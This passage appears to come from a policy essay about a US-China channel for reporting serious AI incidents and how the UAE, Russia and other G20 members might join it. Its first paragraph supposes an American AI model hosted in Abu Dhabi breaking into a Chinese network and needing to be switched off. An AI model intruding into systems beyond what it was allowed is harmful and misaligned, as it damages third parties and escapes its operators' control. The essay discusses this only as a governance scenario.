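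The UAE plans to host a large American-backed AI campus, which gives it a different problem. If an American model running in Abu Dhabi broke into a Chinese network, Emirati officials might be the first people able to switch it off, but the channel would connect only Washington and Beijing. The UAE's leadership has publicly called for governments to share reports of serious incidents, so the pilot's host could invite the UAE to help write the rules for incidents in data centres that serve foreign developers.

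Russia could receive warnings through China, but Beijing would decide which ones to pass on. Putin said in Shenzhen that Russian developers had something to share with partners, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. The host could respond by asking the Russian institute for a containment method. This would be an easy way to find out whether Russia wants to take part in technical work or only to attend.

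The two powers could open the channel to other governments. They could agree on a short version of each notice that leaves out victims' names and details of unrepaired flaws, and send it within a day to any government that appoints a contact and promises to send notices of its own. Japan, the UAE and Russia would then get useful warnings and have a reason to contribute. They would still have no say over what counts as a serious incident, so the arrangement would suit the UAE better than Russia.

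Governments may be able to negotiate something broader at the G20. Trump and Xi expect to meet at its summit in Miami in mid-December, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the presidency, as Stanciuc reports. Japan, Russia and China are members, but the UAE is not, so Britain would have to invite it.
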